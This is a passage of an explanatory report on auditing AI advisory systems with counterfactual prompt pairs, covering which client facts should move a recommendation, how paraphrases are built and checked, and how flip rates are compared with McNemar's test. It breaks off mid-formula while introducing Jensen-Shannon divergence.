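# Auditing whether AI recommendations follow the client's facts or the wording

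## What the audit asks and how a model produces a recommendation

Large language models are programs trained on very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use them to recommend portfolios, treatments, candidates and next steps. The public uses them too, and *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which around half of American and British adults report using them for financial guidance. A sound recommendation should change when a relevant fact about the client changes, but not when only the wording does. An institution can test for both by sending its system pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect and comparing the answers.

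### The two failures

An adviser's file on an invented client reads, "Age 52. Income $85,000. Savings $240,000. Debt $30,000. Moderate risk tolerance. Needs the money in 12 years." The bank's assistant recommends putting 60% in shares.

Now the client types in the same facts herself: "I'm 52 and earn $85,000. I've saved $240,000 and owe $30,000. My risk tolerance is moderate, and I need the money in 12 years." Nothing about her has changed, so the answer should still be about 60%. A third version is identical to the file except that "12 years" becomes "2 years". The market could now fall just before she has to sell, so the share of the portfolio in stocks should drop a good deal.

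Her time horizon is a relevant fact, meaning one that should affect the recommendation under the institution's adopted standard. Rewriting the file in her own voice is a wording change because it edits the text without changing any relevant fact. Two prompts that differ by one deliberate change, of either fact or wording, form a counterfactual pair. The audit looks for recommendations that change when only the wording changes, and for recommendations that stay the same when a relevant fact changes. A system can have either fault without the other, as four imaginary assistants show.

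| Assistant | File, 12 years | Her own words, 12 years | File, 2 years | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 60% | 30% | Passes both tests |
| B | 60% | 45% | 30% | Moves with the wording |
| C | 60% | 60% | 60% | Ignores the horizon |
| D | 60% | 45% | 60% | Fails both tests |

Assistant C gives everybody the same portfolio, so a test of wording alone would rank it level with A. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade other models' answers, scores stability in the same way. A judge that gets every item wrong, but gives the same wrong answer under both phrasings, receives the top stability score of 1.0. This is deliberate, since the benchmark treats correctness as a separate question.

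*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the two requirements a common notation, in which r(x) is the recommendation that follows prompt x. For a wording change w, the system should satisfy r(w(x)) = r(x). For a change of fact c, it should satisfy r(c(x)) = h(r(x)), where h says how the output ought to change in response. In investment advice nobody can write h down exactly (should 60% become 30%, or 25%?), so an auditor usually specifies only a direction and a minimum size for the change, requiring that r(x) − r(c(x)) ≥ d. With d at 10 percentage points, assistants A and B pass with a drop of 30, while C and D fail with a drop of zero. Pres and colleagues also warn that degenerate behaviour can satisfy a consistency measure, and assistant C is an extreme example of such behaviour.

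In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights, stating the odds either as the chance of a good outcome or as the chance of missing it. An 80% chance of success is the same as a 20% chance of no success, so the facts were identical. The models could recommend yes, no or uncertain, and their recommendation differed between the two phrasings in 32.4% of cases. Nearly all of those changes (98.1%) were into or out of "uncertain", while reversals between yes and no occurred in only 0.63% of all cases. The phrasing therefore mostly affected whether the user got a firm answer, which is less serious than a reversal but still matters to someone choosing a treatment.

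*AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (King's Business School, 2026) provides the evidence for advice that varies too little between clients. It describes a comparison of 190 professional advisers with nine language models on the same ten fictional clients. Most of the AI configurations put the clients in similar, cautious portfolios and responded less to differences in their circumstances than the advisers did, although one GPT-5.2 configuration came close to the overall human distribution.

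Human advisers are an imperfect benchmark too, because their recommendations seem to depend partly on who the adviser is. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014), in *Retail Financial Advice*, used Canadian records covering about 800,000 clients. The clients' observable characteristics, including risk tolerance and age, explained 13% of the variation in how much they held in risky assets. Adding the adviser's identity raised that to 32%.

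Making a model less sensitive to wording may also make it less sensitive to facts. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), an audit of financial advice, warns that "steadier advice is not automatically better advice." *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that image-recognition networks were too sensitive to changes irrelevant to the task and too insensitive to changes that mattered. In experiments on handwritten digits, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) found that defences against tiny, meaningless changes made networks less sensitive to changes in the image's actual content. These results don't transfer directly to investment advice, but a vendor who trains an assistant to answer every paraphrase alike may also train it to ignore the words "2 years".

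### Why accuracy is a different question

An accuracy test would compare the 60% with the right answer, but most advice has no single right answer. Ross and Lo (2026) argue in *One Size Fits None* that this is true of portfolios, because the best allocation depends on contested assumptions about returns, correlations and risk aversion, and reasonable advisers will disagree about the same client. They think they can still defend the claim that the correct rule, whatever it is, should not depend on just one line of the client's profile. So they test how sensitive the advice is to its inputs instead of how accurate it is, and they find that it depends on few facts.

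Comparing counterfactual pairs in this way cannot reveal an error that affects all clients equally. An assistant could hold steady under every rewording, respond to every fact in the right direction, and still recommend far too little risk. In the King's comparison, £100,000 grew to an estimated £189,100 over 20 years under the most cautious AI configuration, against £230,700 under the average human recommendation. (A typical 1% annual fee would reduce the human figure to about £190,300.) The institution therefore needs a separate check on the overall level of risk.

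### From prompt to recommendation

The prompt is all the text the model receives. In a commercial product, it usually consists of a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the institution writes and the client normally doesn't see, followed by the client's details or question. Ross and Lo's prompt is typical. They tell the model to act as an experienced financial adviser, give it a client profile and a menu of 20 products, and ask for allocations that sum to 100% and a rationale.

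Software cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes long lists of numbers from the tokens, layer after layer; these numbers are its activations. From the last layer it produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into output probabilities for the next token. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again for the token after that. Picking at random in proportion to the probabilities is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how adventurous the picks are. With scores zᵢ and temperature T, the probability of token i is

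pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the model has written "Shares:" and the next token can only be 60, 70 or 50, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, they are 87%, 12% and just under 2%. At 0, the software picks the token with the highest score, which is 60.

A client who asked this assistant the same question ten times at a temperature of 1 should therefore expect about three answers other than 60%. This report uses "repeat-prompt noise" to mean how much the recommendation varies when somebody sends exactly the same prompt again. Because of this noise, one answer of 60% to the file and one of 70% to the client's own words don't show that the wording made the difference. *JudgeSense* points out that raw disagreement between two phrasings mixes the effect of the rewording with the model's inconsistency on identical prompts.

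Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw but leaves near-ties in place. Suppose 60 and 70 score 1.6 and 1.5 under one wording and 1.5 and 1.6 under another, with 50 still at 0. Their probabilities swap between 47% and 43%, yet the recommendation jumps by ten percentage points. A rewording can also cut the probability of 60 from 67% to 50% and leave the answer at 60, so the auditor sees no change. A hosted model does not always repeat its answer exactly at temperature 0, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change which option scores highest when the scores are close. Zhang and colleagues used temperature 0 throughout, but they also repeated prompts on three of the models and found that changing the phrasing moved recommendations more than repetition did.

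In *Financial advice behavior*, an earlier working paper from the project behind the King's comparison, Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) chose a temperature of 0.5 to balance consistency against human-like variability. That is reasonable for a study that compares models with people, but the natural choice for an audit is the setting that clients get.

How much of this process an auditor can inspect depends on their access to the model. Many institutions use a model through a provider's interface, which returns text and sometimes the probabilities of the most likely tokens, while the activations stay on the provider's computers. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so an auditor can read and alter its activations, as the internal methods require. Choukhmane and colleagues acknowledge that using a closed model makes their results harder to reproduce, but they chose GPT-5.2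 because households are more likely to use such a model. An institution that audits its own assistant has even less choice, because it has to test the model it runs.

### The object of the audit is the whole system

Besides that model, the deployed system that produces the advice includes the system prompt, the template that lays out the client's details, any documents the software retrieves, tools such as web search, and any program that turns the finished text into an order or a score. Changing any of these can change how the recommendation responds to facts and to wording.

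Ross and Lo ran the same four models with and without web search. Search spread the portfolios across more products, but for three of the four models it also made different clients' portfolios more alike. On a scale from 0 (no overlap between two clients' portfolios) to 1 (identical portfolios), GPT-5.4 rose from 0.36 to 0.43 with search. Whether the model searched depended heavily on the prompt. It used search for none of the profiles when the prompt only made the tool available, 0.7% when the prompt encouraged its use, and 99.9% when the prompt required it. Two banks using the same model and search tool could therefore give noticeably different advice because of one sentence in the system prompt.

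Irrelevant background text in the prompt can also distort recommendations. Baeckström and Matkovskyy added a human adviser's profile to some prompts, including the adviser's age, experience and personal investments, and told the models to disregard any bias from that background. Gemini's recommendations still followed the adviser's own risk appetite, most strongly for the riskiest portfolios. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers removed the profile. ChatGPT showed essentially no such effect with or without the profile.

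Retrieval from fixed documents does not guarantee consistent advice. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that two equivalent queries can produce different recommendations even with access to the same evidence. Choukhmane and colleagues passed the model's prose advice to a second, smaller model, which converted it into dollar amounts. In a product built that way, the conversion is another step at which phrasing can affect the result.

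### Two older methods behind the audit

Economists ran experiments of this kind on people long before anyone tried them on language models. In a correspondence study, researchers answer real advertisements with fictitious applications that they have matched or randomised, and count the replies. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to over 1,300 employers' advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They randomly assigned white-sounding names to half of the résumés and African-American-sounding names to the rest. Résumés with white-sounding names received about one callback for every 10 sent, and the others about one for every 15. Because the names were assigned at random, the gap can be attributed to them.

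They also varied a relevant fact, the applicant's credentials, in the same experiment. Each employer typically received two stronger and two weaker résumés, with an African-American-sounding name on one of each. Stronger credentials brought nearly 30% more callbacks under white-sounding names and a smaller improvement under African-American-sounding ones. The irrelevant name had weakened employers' response to the relevant credentials. Separate experiments on names and credentials could easily have missed this effect, so auditors of AI systems have a reason to vary facts and wording together.

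For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors with different starting portfolios to meet human financial advisers. The advisers pushed higher-fee funds even when the auditor already had a well-diversified, low-cost portfolio. Choukhmane and colleagues have since run a test similar to the résumé experiment on a language model, adding labels such as "I am a man" to prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender. The model recommended larger holdings of diversified share funds when the same prompt carried a male label. This effect accounted for about a third of the gap between men and women, and differences in what they had written accounted for the rest. Race labels left the recommendations essentially unchanged.

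The rest of the method comes from software testing. Engineers often have to test programs whose correct output nobody knows. In metamorphic testing, they change the input in a known way and check that the two outputs are related as they should be. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied the idea to language software with a toolkit called CheckList. Its invariance tests make a change that should not affect the output, while its directional expectation tests make one that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Neither kind of test requires an answer key or access to the program's internals, so a customer can run both on a vendor's product.

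Ribeiro and colleagues tried both tests on services that rate the sentiment of messages to airlines. Swapping one place name for another changed the rating from Google's service in 20.8% of cases. Adding a hostile phrase such as "You are lame" should never make a message's rating more positive, yet in 34.6% of cases the service's score rose by more than the 0.1 that the test allowed. Those figures date from 2019 and concern much simpler systems than today's assistants, but *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applies the same logic to models that learn a task from examples in the prompt.

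An auditor can send both versions of one case to a language model, each in a fresh session, as many times as the budget allows. Bertrand and Mullainathan could not do this with employers, who would have become suspicious if they received the same résumé twice under different names, so they compared averages across many employers. An auditor's cases can start from real clients' words. One 25-year-old in the survey by Choukhmane and colleagues wrote that they earned about $75,000, had about $80,000 saved and paid $1,700 a month in rent. For their simulation, the researchers changed the income to $68,810, the savings to $24,380 and the age to 26, and left the rest of the message unchanged, including the complaint about falling interest rates. An audit would change those three facts one at a time, so that the auditor could tell which one changed the advice.

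## Deciding what should change the recommendation and writing the test cases

Before the institution can grade the assistant's answers, it has to decide what they should depend on. It starts by listing everything a prompt might contain and sorting the items into relevant facts, wording and irrelevant facts. An irrelevant fact, such as the client's first name, is true of the client but should not change the recommendation. For each relevant fact, the institution also writes down which way the recommendation should move when that fact changes. It should finish this before running the model, because people can justify almost any answer once they have seen it.

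### What the suitability rules settle

Investment advice is a good worked example because regulators have already listed the facts an adviser must consider. In the United States, Regulation Best Interest covers brokers' recommendations to retail customers. eCFR's *Regulation best interest* (the government's online text as of 12 August 2026) requires a broker to have a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation is in the particular customer's best interest, given their investment profile. The profile includes age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, liquidity needs and risk tolerance, plus anything else the customer discloses in connection with the recommendation.

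*2111. Suitability*, an older rule from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, has the same list. It does not apply to recommendations covered by Regulation Best Interest, but FINRA's guidance on it is still useful because it explains the terms. A time horizon is how long the customer expects to invest to reach a particular goal. Liquidity needs are how much she may need to turn investments into cash quickly without a significant loss. Risk tolerance is her "ability and willingness to lose some or all" of the investment in exchange for higher potential returns.

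The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) *Staff Bulletin* on the duty of care adds marital status, assets and debts. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, explains why such details matter in its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023). Marriage can limit a client's legal capacity to commit assets shared with a partner, a child starting university changes the household's finances, and an insecure job makes losses harder to bear.

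These lists cover what an adviser should consider, but mostly don't specify which way each fact should change the advice, or by how much. FINRA comes closest to doing so for time horizon, where it says customers with long horizons can generally take more risk, though some don't want to and others can't. So the institution has to decide for itself which way each fact should change the advice for a particular client, with everything else held fixed.

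It should also note which version of the rules it used. In its *Request to ESMA for technical advice* (2026), the European Commission expects the EU's Retail Investment Strategy, a package that revises investor-protection law, to appear in the Official Journal by January 2027 and to apply from July 2029. ESMA (2026) has said it may update its guidelines to match.

### A specification for one client

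A hypothetical bank might write the following table for the 52-year-old woman in the adviser's file, who has $240,000 saved. The bank chooses the thresholds, which are in percentage points of the portfolio.

| Input | Change to test | Class | Expected effect on the stock allocation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time horizon | 12 years to 2 years | Relevant fact | Falls by at least 10 points |
| Risk tolerance | Moderate to conservative | Relevant fact | Falls by at least 10 points |
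| Liquidity needs | Add a $100,000 house purchase next year | Relevant fact | Falls by at least 15 points |
| Debt | $30,000 to $150,000 | Relevant fact | Does not rise |
| Age | 52 to 62, horizon still 12 years | Relevant fact | Does not rise, and falls by less than 10 points |
| Marital status | Single to married | Undecided | Report the result without a pass or fail |
| First name | Karen to Kevin | Irrelevant fact | No change beyond repeat-prompt noise |
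| Voice | File notes to her own sentences | Wording | No change beyond repeat-prompt noise |

Simple arithmetic can justify some of the thresholds. If the bank sets aside $100,000 in cash for the house and puts 60% of the remaining $140,000 in stocks, she holds $84,000 in stocks, or 35% of her savings, down 25 percentage points from the original 60%. The bank requires a drop of only 15 points, which leaves room for reasonable advisers to disagree.

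The age row shows why "everything else held fixed" matters. ESMA treats age as important mostly for what it implies about how much risk a client will accept and how long she will hold an investment. This client's file already gives both, so making her ten years older should have little effect on the recommendation. If the file left out her investment horizon, the same change in age should matter much more.

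Some combinations of facts have no sensible expected number. Ross and Lo distinguish willingness to take risk from the capacity for it, which depends on resources, time horizon and liquidity needs. They also warn that investors overstate their tolerance in rising markets and understate it after losses. A client who calls herself aggressive but needs all her money in two years has the willingness without the capacity. ESMA tells firms to contact the client when they find a material contradiction like this, so the assistant's correct response may be a question. Missing facts raise the same issue. Under FINRA's guidance, a broker can't make assumptions about facts that a customer declines to provide, but may still make a recommendation if the rest of the profile supports it. If the auditor deletes "moderate risk tolerance" from the file and the assistant still recommends 60% without mentioning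 the missing fact, as if it were still there, that should count as a failure.

### Cases that are hard to classify

Hedged language can express doubt about a fact that matters to the recommendation, or it can just be polite. "I need the money in about 12 years, but it could be much sooner" shows that the client's horizon is uncertain, while "Sorry to bother you, I was just wondering" has no bearing on the investment. The auditor can usually separate the two by asking what the client is unsure about. Doubt about a relevant fact changes that fact, and FINRA says that a broker may not be able to rely on a customer's answers when there are signs that the customer is unclear about them. More caution or a follow-up question would then be reasonable. An apologetic tone is part of the wording and should not affect the recommendation. "I think my risk tolerance is moderate" could express real doubt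 or just politeness, so it should stay out of the pass-or-fail cases.

A client's own account may also reveal how much she knows about investing. Knowledge and experience are relevant under the European rules, so this could be a reason to advise a clumsy writer differently, though a weak one. ESMA wants firms to check knowledge with objective questions instead of relying on self-assessment, and tells them not to predict a client's experience from assumptions. Spelling and vocabulary are poorer evidence than either self-assessment or assumptions. The auditor can address this by putting the same statement in both versions, for instance "I have held index funds for ten years". The style then adds little that could legitimately change the advice. If the bank's real product never asks about experience, the auditor has also found a gap in the intake form.

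Auditors need to decide separately for each kind of recommendation whether demographic details should affect it. A patient's sex matters when a doctor is choosing a drug that can harm a fetus, but should not matter when deciding whether a cut needs stitches. In finance, Choukhmane and colleagues regard the effect of their male and female labels as ambiguous. The model might have drawn a reasonable inference about risk tolerance or repeated a stereotype from its training data. An audit can remove much of this ambiguity by giving the client's risk tolerance and financial needs in every prompt, so that the model has less to infer from the label.

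### Who decides, and what they record

The people accountable for the advice should write the table. In a bank, they are compliance staff and practising advisers. The vendor and the team that built the assistant can comment, but they have an interest in lenient thresholds.

An institution could copy the procedure in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, ProtectionBench, tests which of two things a model deals with first, such as a healthy dog standing in five centimetres of water or an e-book reader that has just fallen in. Five reviewers who had not seen any model's answers judged each scene. The researchers kept a scene only if at least four reviewers agreed that the object faced the larger short-term harm, that everyday knowledge was enough to tell, that no missing detail would change the comparison, and that both actions were natural.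 They finalised all 34 families of scenes before running the models.

The question about missing details is especially useful for financial cases. A reviewer might object that a two-year horizon needn't reduce the stock allocation if the client has a large pension elsewhere, and the bank could then add "no other assets" to the file. Li and colleagues also say that their label records which side faces the larger physical harm, not what anyone morally ought to do. Similarly, advisers can agree that a shorter horizon calls for fewer stocks without agreeing that 60% is the right allocation.

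For every row, the bank should record the class, the expected direction, the smallest acceptable change, the reason, the rule it relied on, the reviewers' votes and the date. FINRA already expects something similar when a broker leaves out a listed factor. The broker needs a reasonable basis, "documented with specificity", for believing the factor is irrelevant, and can record this once for a whole category of customers. FINRA's examples are age, when the customer is a company or other entity, and liquidity needs, when the firm will recommend only liquid securities. If reviewers disagree, as they might over marital status, the bank can report the result without scoring it.

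### Building profiles and pairs

Testing one client is too few, because an assistant may respond to the time horizon of a 52-year-old and ignore that of a 30-year-old. In real client files, older clients tend to have more savings and shorter horizons, so an auditor can't tell which of these affected the advice. Invented profiles can vary these facts independently.

Latin hypercube sampling does this with few profiles. For four profiles, the auditor divides the range of each fact into four equal bands and picks one value from each band. She then shuffles each list separately and reads across. With ages from 25 to 75 and savings from zero to $400,000, one possible result is this:

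| Profile | Age | Savings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 31 | $150,000 |
| 2 | 44 | $350,000 |
| 3 | 56 | $50,000 |
| 4 | 69 | $250,000 |

Every band of both facts appears exactly once, and the correlation between age and savings is almost zero. Shuffling doesn't guarantee a correlation this weak. If the auditor adds income as a third fact, the shuffle could happen to give the highest income to the client with the smallest savings, the next highest to the next smallest, and so on. She then couldn't separate the effect of income on the recommendation from the effect of savings. She should check the correlations and reshuffle if any are far from zero.

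Ross and Lo used this method to generate 1,000 profiles from ten listed characteristics, including age, debt, education and number of dependents. Testing every combination of values would have taken about 165 million profiles. No two of the five numerical characteristics had a correlation above 0.07.

But choosing each fact independently produces some unrealistic clients. Those ranges allow a 25-year-old who earns $15,000 and has $8 million saved, or a 75-year-old with a horizon of more than 30 years. Ross and Lo recommend also testing on realistic profiles drawn from survey data. An auditor can delete the unrealistic clients, but each deletion brings back a little of the correlation between facts, so she needs to check it again afterwards.

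Each profile then becomes a set of counterfactual pairs, one for every row of the specification. Changing one fact may take several edits, because people repeat themselves. Choukhmane and colleagues wrote rules for this when they put new numbers into clients' messages. If a client writes "I retire in 13 years", their software replaces the 13 with 65 minus the new age. It converts an annual income into an hourly wage by dividing by 52 weeks and 40 hours, so $85,000 becomes $40.87 an hour. They left rent, grocery bills and debts as the client had written them, which suited their simulation but could leave a low earner with a rent she can't pay. An auditor should check the edited message for contradictions, because the assistant may be reacting to an absurd budget rather than to the income.

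### Checking that a paraphrase kept the meaning

For the wording tests, each profile also needs a set of paraphrases. Another language model can write these with little effort, but it may change a fact without anybody noticing. For example, "needs the money in 12 years" could become "is investing for the long run", and the resulting difference in advice would look like sensitivity to wording.

Li and colleagues guarded against this in three stages. First, they had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite each of their 285 prompts once, without answering it. They told it to keep the people or animals, objects, physical conditions, numbers, waiting times and the order of the two options, and not to add hazards, conclusions about risk, moral rules or a third option. Next, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash each compared every rewrite with its original, without seeing the other's verdict. They judged separately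 whether the meaning was the same, whether the task's constraints had survived, whether the English was natural, and whether the wording had changed substantially. The researchers discarded any rewrite that either model rejected on any of these counts, rather than repairing it, which left 262 of the 285 (92%). Finally, they read 50 of the rewrites themselves and found no edits that changed the meaning.

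Auditors can easily overlook the requirement that each rewrite change the wording substantially. Without it, a rewriting model could pass every check by moving a comma, and the assistant's recommendations would look very steady because the wording had barely changed.

The filter still has weak points. If the 50 paraphrases were a random sample, finding no errors among them would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%, or 15 of the 262. GLM 5.3 Flash was also one of the four models tested with the paraphrases, so a misreading peculiar to it could affect both the filter and the results. An auditor would do better to use judges that aren't being tested. Strict filtering also favours mild rewrites. Li and colleagues detected no reliable shift in any of the four models' choices, but they limit that finding to the kind of rewrites they tested.

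For financial prompts, the auditor can add a mechanical check in which a person or program extracts the client's facts from the paraphrase alone and compares them with the original profile. The paraphrase fails if there is any mismatch. She also needs some very small rewordings to match small changes of fact. Changing "12 years" to "2 years" deletes one character, so its matched paraphrase, which alters about as much text, might be "12 yrs". With 50 profiles, six changes of fact and five paraphrases each, the set has 600 prompts including the originals. Sending each one 20 times would take 12,000 calls.

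### What real clients write

Generated paraphrases include all the facts, while real messages usually leave some out. Choukhmane and colleagues collected messages from American adults recruited through Prolific, an online survey platform. They asked each person to describe their finances to an AI adviser and then request advice on spending and investing. After removing 33 responses that Prolific had flagged as probably AI-written and 14 unusable ones, they had 952. The descriptions averaged 43 words. About 65% contained a specific number, and only 34% contained a dollar amount. A paraphrase of the bank's complete file wouldn't test how the adviser handles this vagueness. Survey answers aren't quite real client messages either, because respondents couldn't reply to the adviser's questions.

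The researchers then simulated 1,000 people following the model's advice every year from age 22 to 89. For each person and year, they picked a message from a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, inserted the simulated person's figures, and sent it to GPT-5.2. A second model converted the advice into dollar amounts. The simulation then drew that year's market returns and any change in job or pay, and used the results as the next year's starting point.

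They also ran the simulation with an "academic prompt," which told the model to act as an adviser trained in household finance, listed the client's circumstances in full, and supplied assumptions such as a 2% real return on safe savings. This brought the advice closer to economic theory. The share of recommended saving rates that were exact multiples of 10% fell from 30.7% with clients' own messages to 14.6% with the academic prompt. Spending after a job loss also fell less than it had with the original messages, when it dropped by about half even though the simulated people had savings to draw on. The researchers estimated how patient a saver would have to be for the advice to make sense. The estimated discount factor fell from 1.044, which means caring more about next year's spending than this year's, to a more believable 0.99. Under both prompts, however, the recommended stock allocation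 drifted with the market instead of being rebalanced.

The academic prompt added facts and economic assumptions. It also included a direct request for the numbers, which removed the second model's conversion step. These gains therefore should not be credited to better wording. To measure the effect of the academic style alone, an auditor would have to give the plain version the same facts, assumptions and output format.

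Next, the researchers compared groups of clients by running the simulation with messages from only one group at a time, while keeping everyone's luck with jobs and markets the same. They summarise the resulting gaps as 4 to 5% of wealth at retirement. The detailed figures are for age 60:

| Messages from | Compared with | Wealth at 60 | Total saved | Allocation to risky assets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
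| People with low financial literacy | High literacy | 4.1% lower | No clear difference | 2.35 points lower |
| People who had not used AI for financial advice | Those who had | 5.7% lower | 4.3% lower | No clear difference |
| Women | Men | 4.1% lower | No clear difference | 3.48 points lower |

For gender, they went on to separate the effect of what people write from the effect of who the model thinks is writing. They added the male and female labels at random to the 83% of messages that did not mention the writer's gender, and fitted the equation

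Y = β_D × FemaleAuthor + β_S × FemaleLabel + δ + ε

where Y is the recommended allocation to risky assets, δ adjusts for age, income and employment group, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. FemaleAuthor is 1 if a woman wrote the message, and FemaleLabel is 1 if the added sentence says "woman". The estimate of β_D was −0.92 percentage points and that of β_S was −0.54, making a total gap of 1.46 points, about a third of it due to the label. The total is less than half of the 3.48 points in the table, and Choukhmane and colleagues think it probably understates the gap, which was larger among messages that stated the writer's gender. They did not attempt the same split for literacy or AI experience, so nobody can say how much of those gaps comes from the model treating equivalent messages differently.

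If the bank has classified gender as irrelevant, the 0.54-point difference is a failure, though a small one. The 0.92-point difference is harder to judge because the messages differed in content as well as style. Women more often mentioned debt, certificates of deposit and credit unions, while men more often mentioned stocks and investment strategies, so some of the difference in advice may have been a proper response to different circumstances or preferences. To isolate the effect of wording, an auditor can have someone list every relevant fact in a real message, noting what the client is unsure of or leaves out, and write a plain file note with exactly the same content. The message and the note then form a counterfactual pair that differs only in wording.

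## Testing whether wording alone changes the recommendation

A wording test needs a comparison edit as well as the edit that prompted the audit. Suppose the bank's assistant recommends a different portfolio for 15% of clients when the auditor changes their first name from Karen to Kevin. If 14% of the recommendations also change when she replaces "needs the money in 12 years" with "requires the money in 12 years", what looks like sex discrimination may have nothing to do with the name.

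### The procedure

1. Fix the facts in each profile. Keep the system prompt, model version, temperature and order of any answer options the same throughout.
2. Make the edit being tested, such as Karen to Kevin, in every profile.
3. Send each original prompt again without changing anything, in a fresh session, to measure repeat-prompt noise.
4. Send a matched paraphrase of each original.
5. Turn every answer into a category or number, using rules written beforehand. Whoever does this should not know which version of the prompt produced the answer.
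6. Compare the tested edit with the matched paraphrase, profile by profile.

Step 4 comes from *Compared to What?* by Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026). They measure the size of an edit by dividing the number of tokens it inserts, deletes or replaces by the number of tokens in the original. They gave GPT-5.2 up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase that matched the edit's size to within half a percentage point. If none came that close, they normally used the nearest attempt that did not exceed the target. In one patient's 58-token message, changing the patient's sex altered one token, and so did the matched paraphrase, which changed a "somewhat intense" ache to a "fairly intense" one.

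Larger paraphrases change more answers. Yang and colleagues paraphrased 100 medical cases at five sizes and asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, whether each patient could manage at home. About 6% of the answers flipped when the paraphrase changed 5% of the tokens, and about 14% flipped when it changed 60%. When the question was whether the patient should come in, the flip rate rose from 5% to 13%. If an auditor compared a one-word name change with a complete rewrite, almost any sensitivity to names would look small.

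Step 5 can also create false flips, since most assistants reply in prose. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) used a second model to extract the recommendation from each reply. A human reviewer who could not see the model's verdicts read 50 replies and reached the same verdict on every one. The coding rules also need a category for replies that recommend nothing, because most of the changes Zhang and colleagues found were to or from "uncertain".

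### Why repeating the prompt is not enough

In this invented audit, a bank's assistant puts each of 400 clients in a cautious, balanced or growth portfolio. The flip rate is the share of clients tested whose portfolio changes between two versions of the prompt.

| Second version of the prompt | Clients whose portfolio changes | Flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same prompt again | 12 | 3% |
| Karen becomes Kevin | 60 | 15% |
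| Matched paraphrase | 56 | 14% |

An auditor who had only the first two rows could tell that something other than random sampling had changed the answers, but not that it was the client's sex. The name change flips five times as many portfolios as repetition does, and a significance test would put the probability of so large a gap arising by chance below one in a million.

When an auditor sends the same prompt twice, the tokens don't change. Any edit changes the tokens and so the model's activations, which can tip a close decision regardless of what the edit means. Yang and colleagues describe an edit to the client's sex as a compound treatment, because the auditor can't change the sex in a prompt without also changing the text. A matched paraphrase, which changes the wording but keeps the client's facts the same, estimates how much of the effect comes from changing the text at all.

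To compare the two edits, the auditor uses McNemar's test, which is designed for paired yes-or-no results. She sorts the clients by which edits changed their portfolio:

| | Paraphrase flips it | Paraphrase doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Name change flips it** | 35 | 25 |
| **Name change doesn't** | 21 | 319 |

The 35 clients who flipped both times and the 319 who never did provide no evidence about which edit is stronger. That leaves 46 clients, and if the two edits were equally disruptive, these should split about evenly. With b = 25 and c = 21, the test statistic is

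χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (4 − 1)² / 46 ≈ 0.20

which gives a p-value of about 0.66. In other words, if the edits were equally disruptive, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 21 would turn up about two times in three. The audit has found no sign that the name matters more than any other small change of text.

The bank has not shown that the name makes no difference, either. The gap between the two flip rates is one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2.3 to +4.3. If the bank had decided beforehand to tolerate an excess of up to five points, it could reasonably accept this result, but with a limit of two points it would need to test more clients.

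McNemar's test also doesn't account for the direction of the flips. Suppose that 48 of the 60 name-change flips moved the client to a riskier portfolio when her name was changed to Kevin, while the paraphrase flips went 28 each way. The table and the p-value would be the same, but the assistant would be giving men and women different advice. So the auditor should also count how many flips went up and how many went down. A 48–12 split would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tries.

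Yang and colleagues' results show how much the choice of comparison matters. They tested 24 combinations of four kinds of edit, three medical questions and two models. In 14 of them, the edit changed the answers more than repetition did. In 12 of those 14, they could not distinguish the edit's effect from that of a matched paraphrase. They caution that the two tests used different statistics and that the paraphrase test was more demanding in other ways, so the paraphrases may not account for the whole drop from 14 to two.

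### Swapping a patient's sex

The main experiment used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after removing those in which the patient's sex was clinically relevant. The researchers swapped every gendered word in each question, and separately paraphrased one randomly chosen sentence to change the text by the same amount. The 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases after the swap and 14.1% after the paraphrase (p = 0.27). Without the paraphrases for comparison, the 14.9% could have been mistaken for the effect of the patient's sex.

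The 70-billion-parameter version changed its answers less often, but it did change them more after the swap (7.4% of cases) than after the paraphrase (6.0%; p = 0.038). So the larger model may well be slightly sensitive to the patient's sex, but the excess is 1.4 percentage points, not the 7.4 that a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest.

### Three ways to measure a change

The flip rate is easy to explain to a board, but it misses any change too small to alter the final answer, such as a fall in the probability of "balanced" from 95% to 85%. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) picks up that shift because it compares the probabilities of all the options. For probabilities P before the edit, Q after it, and their average M,

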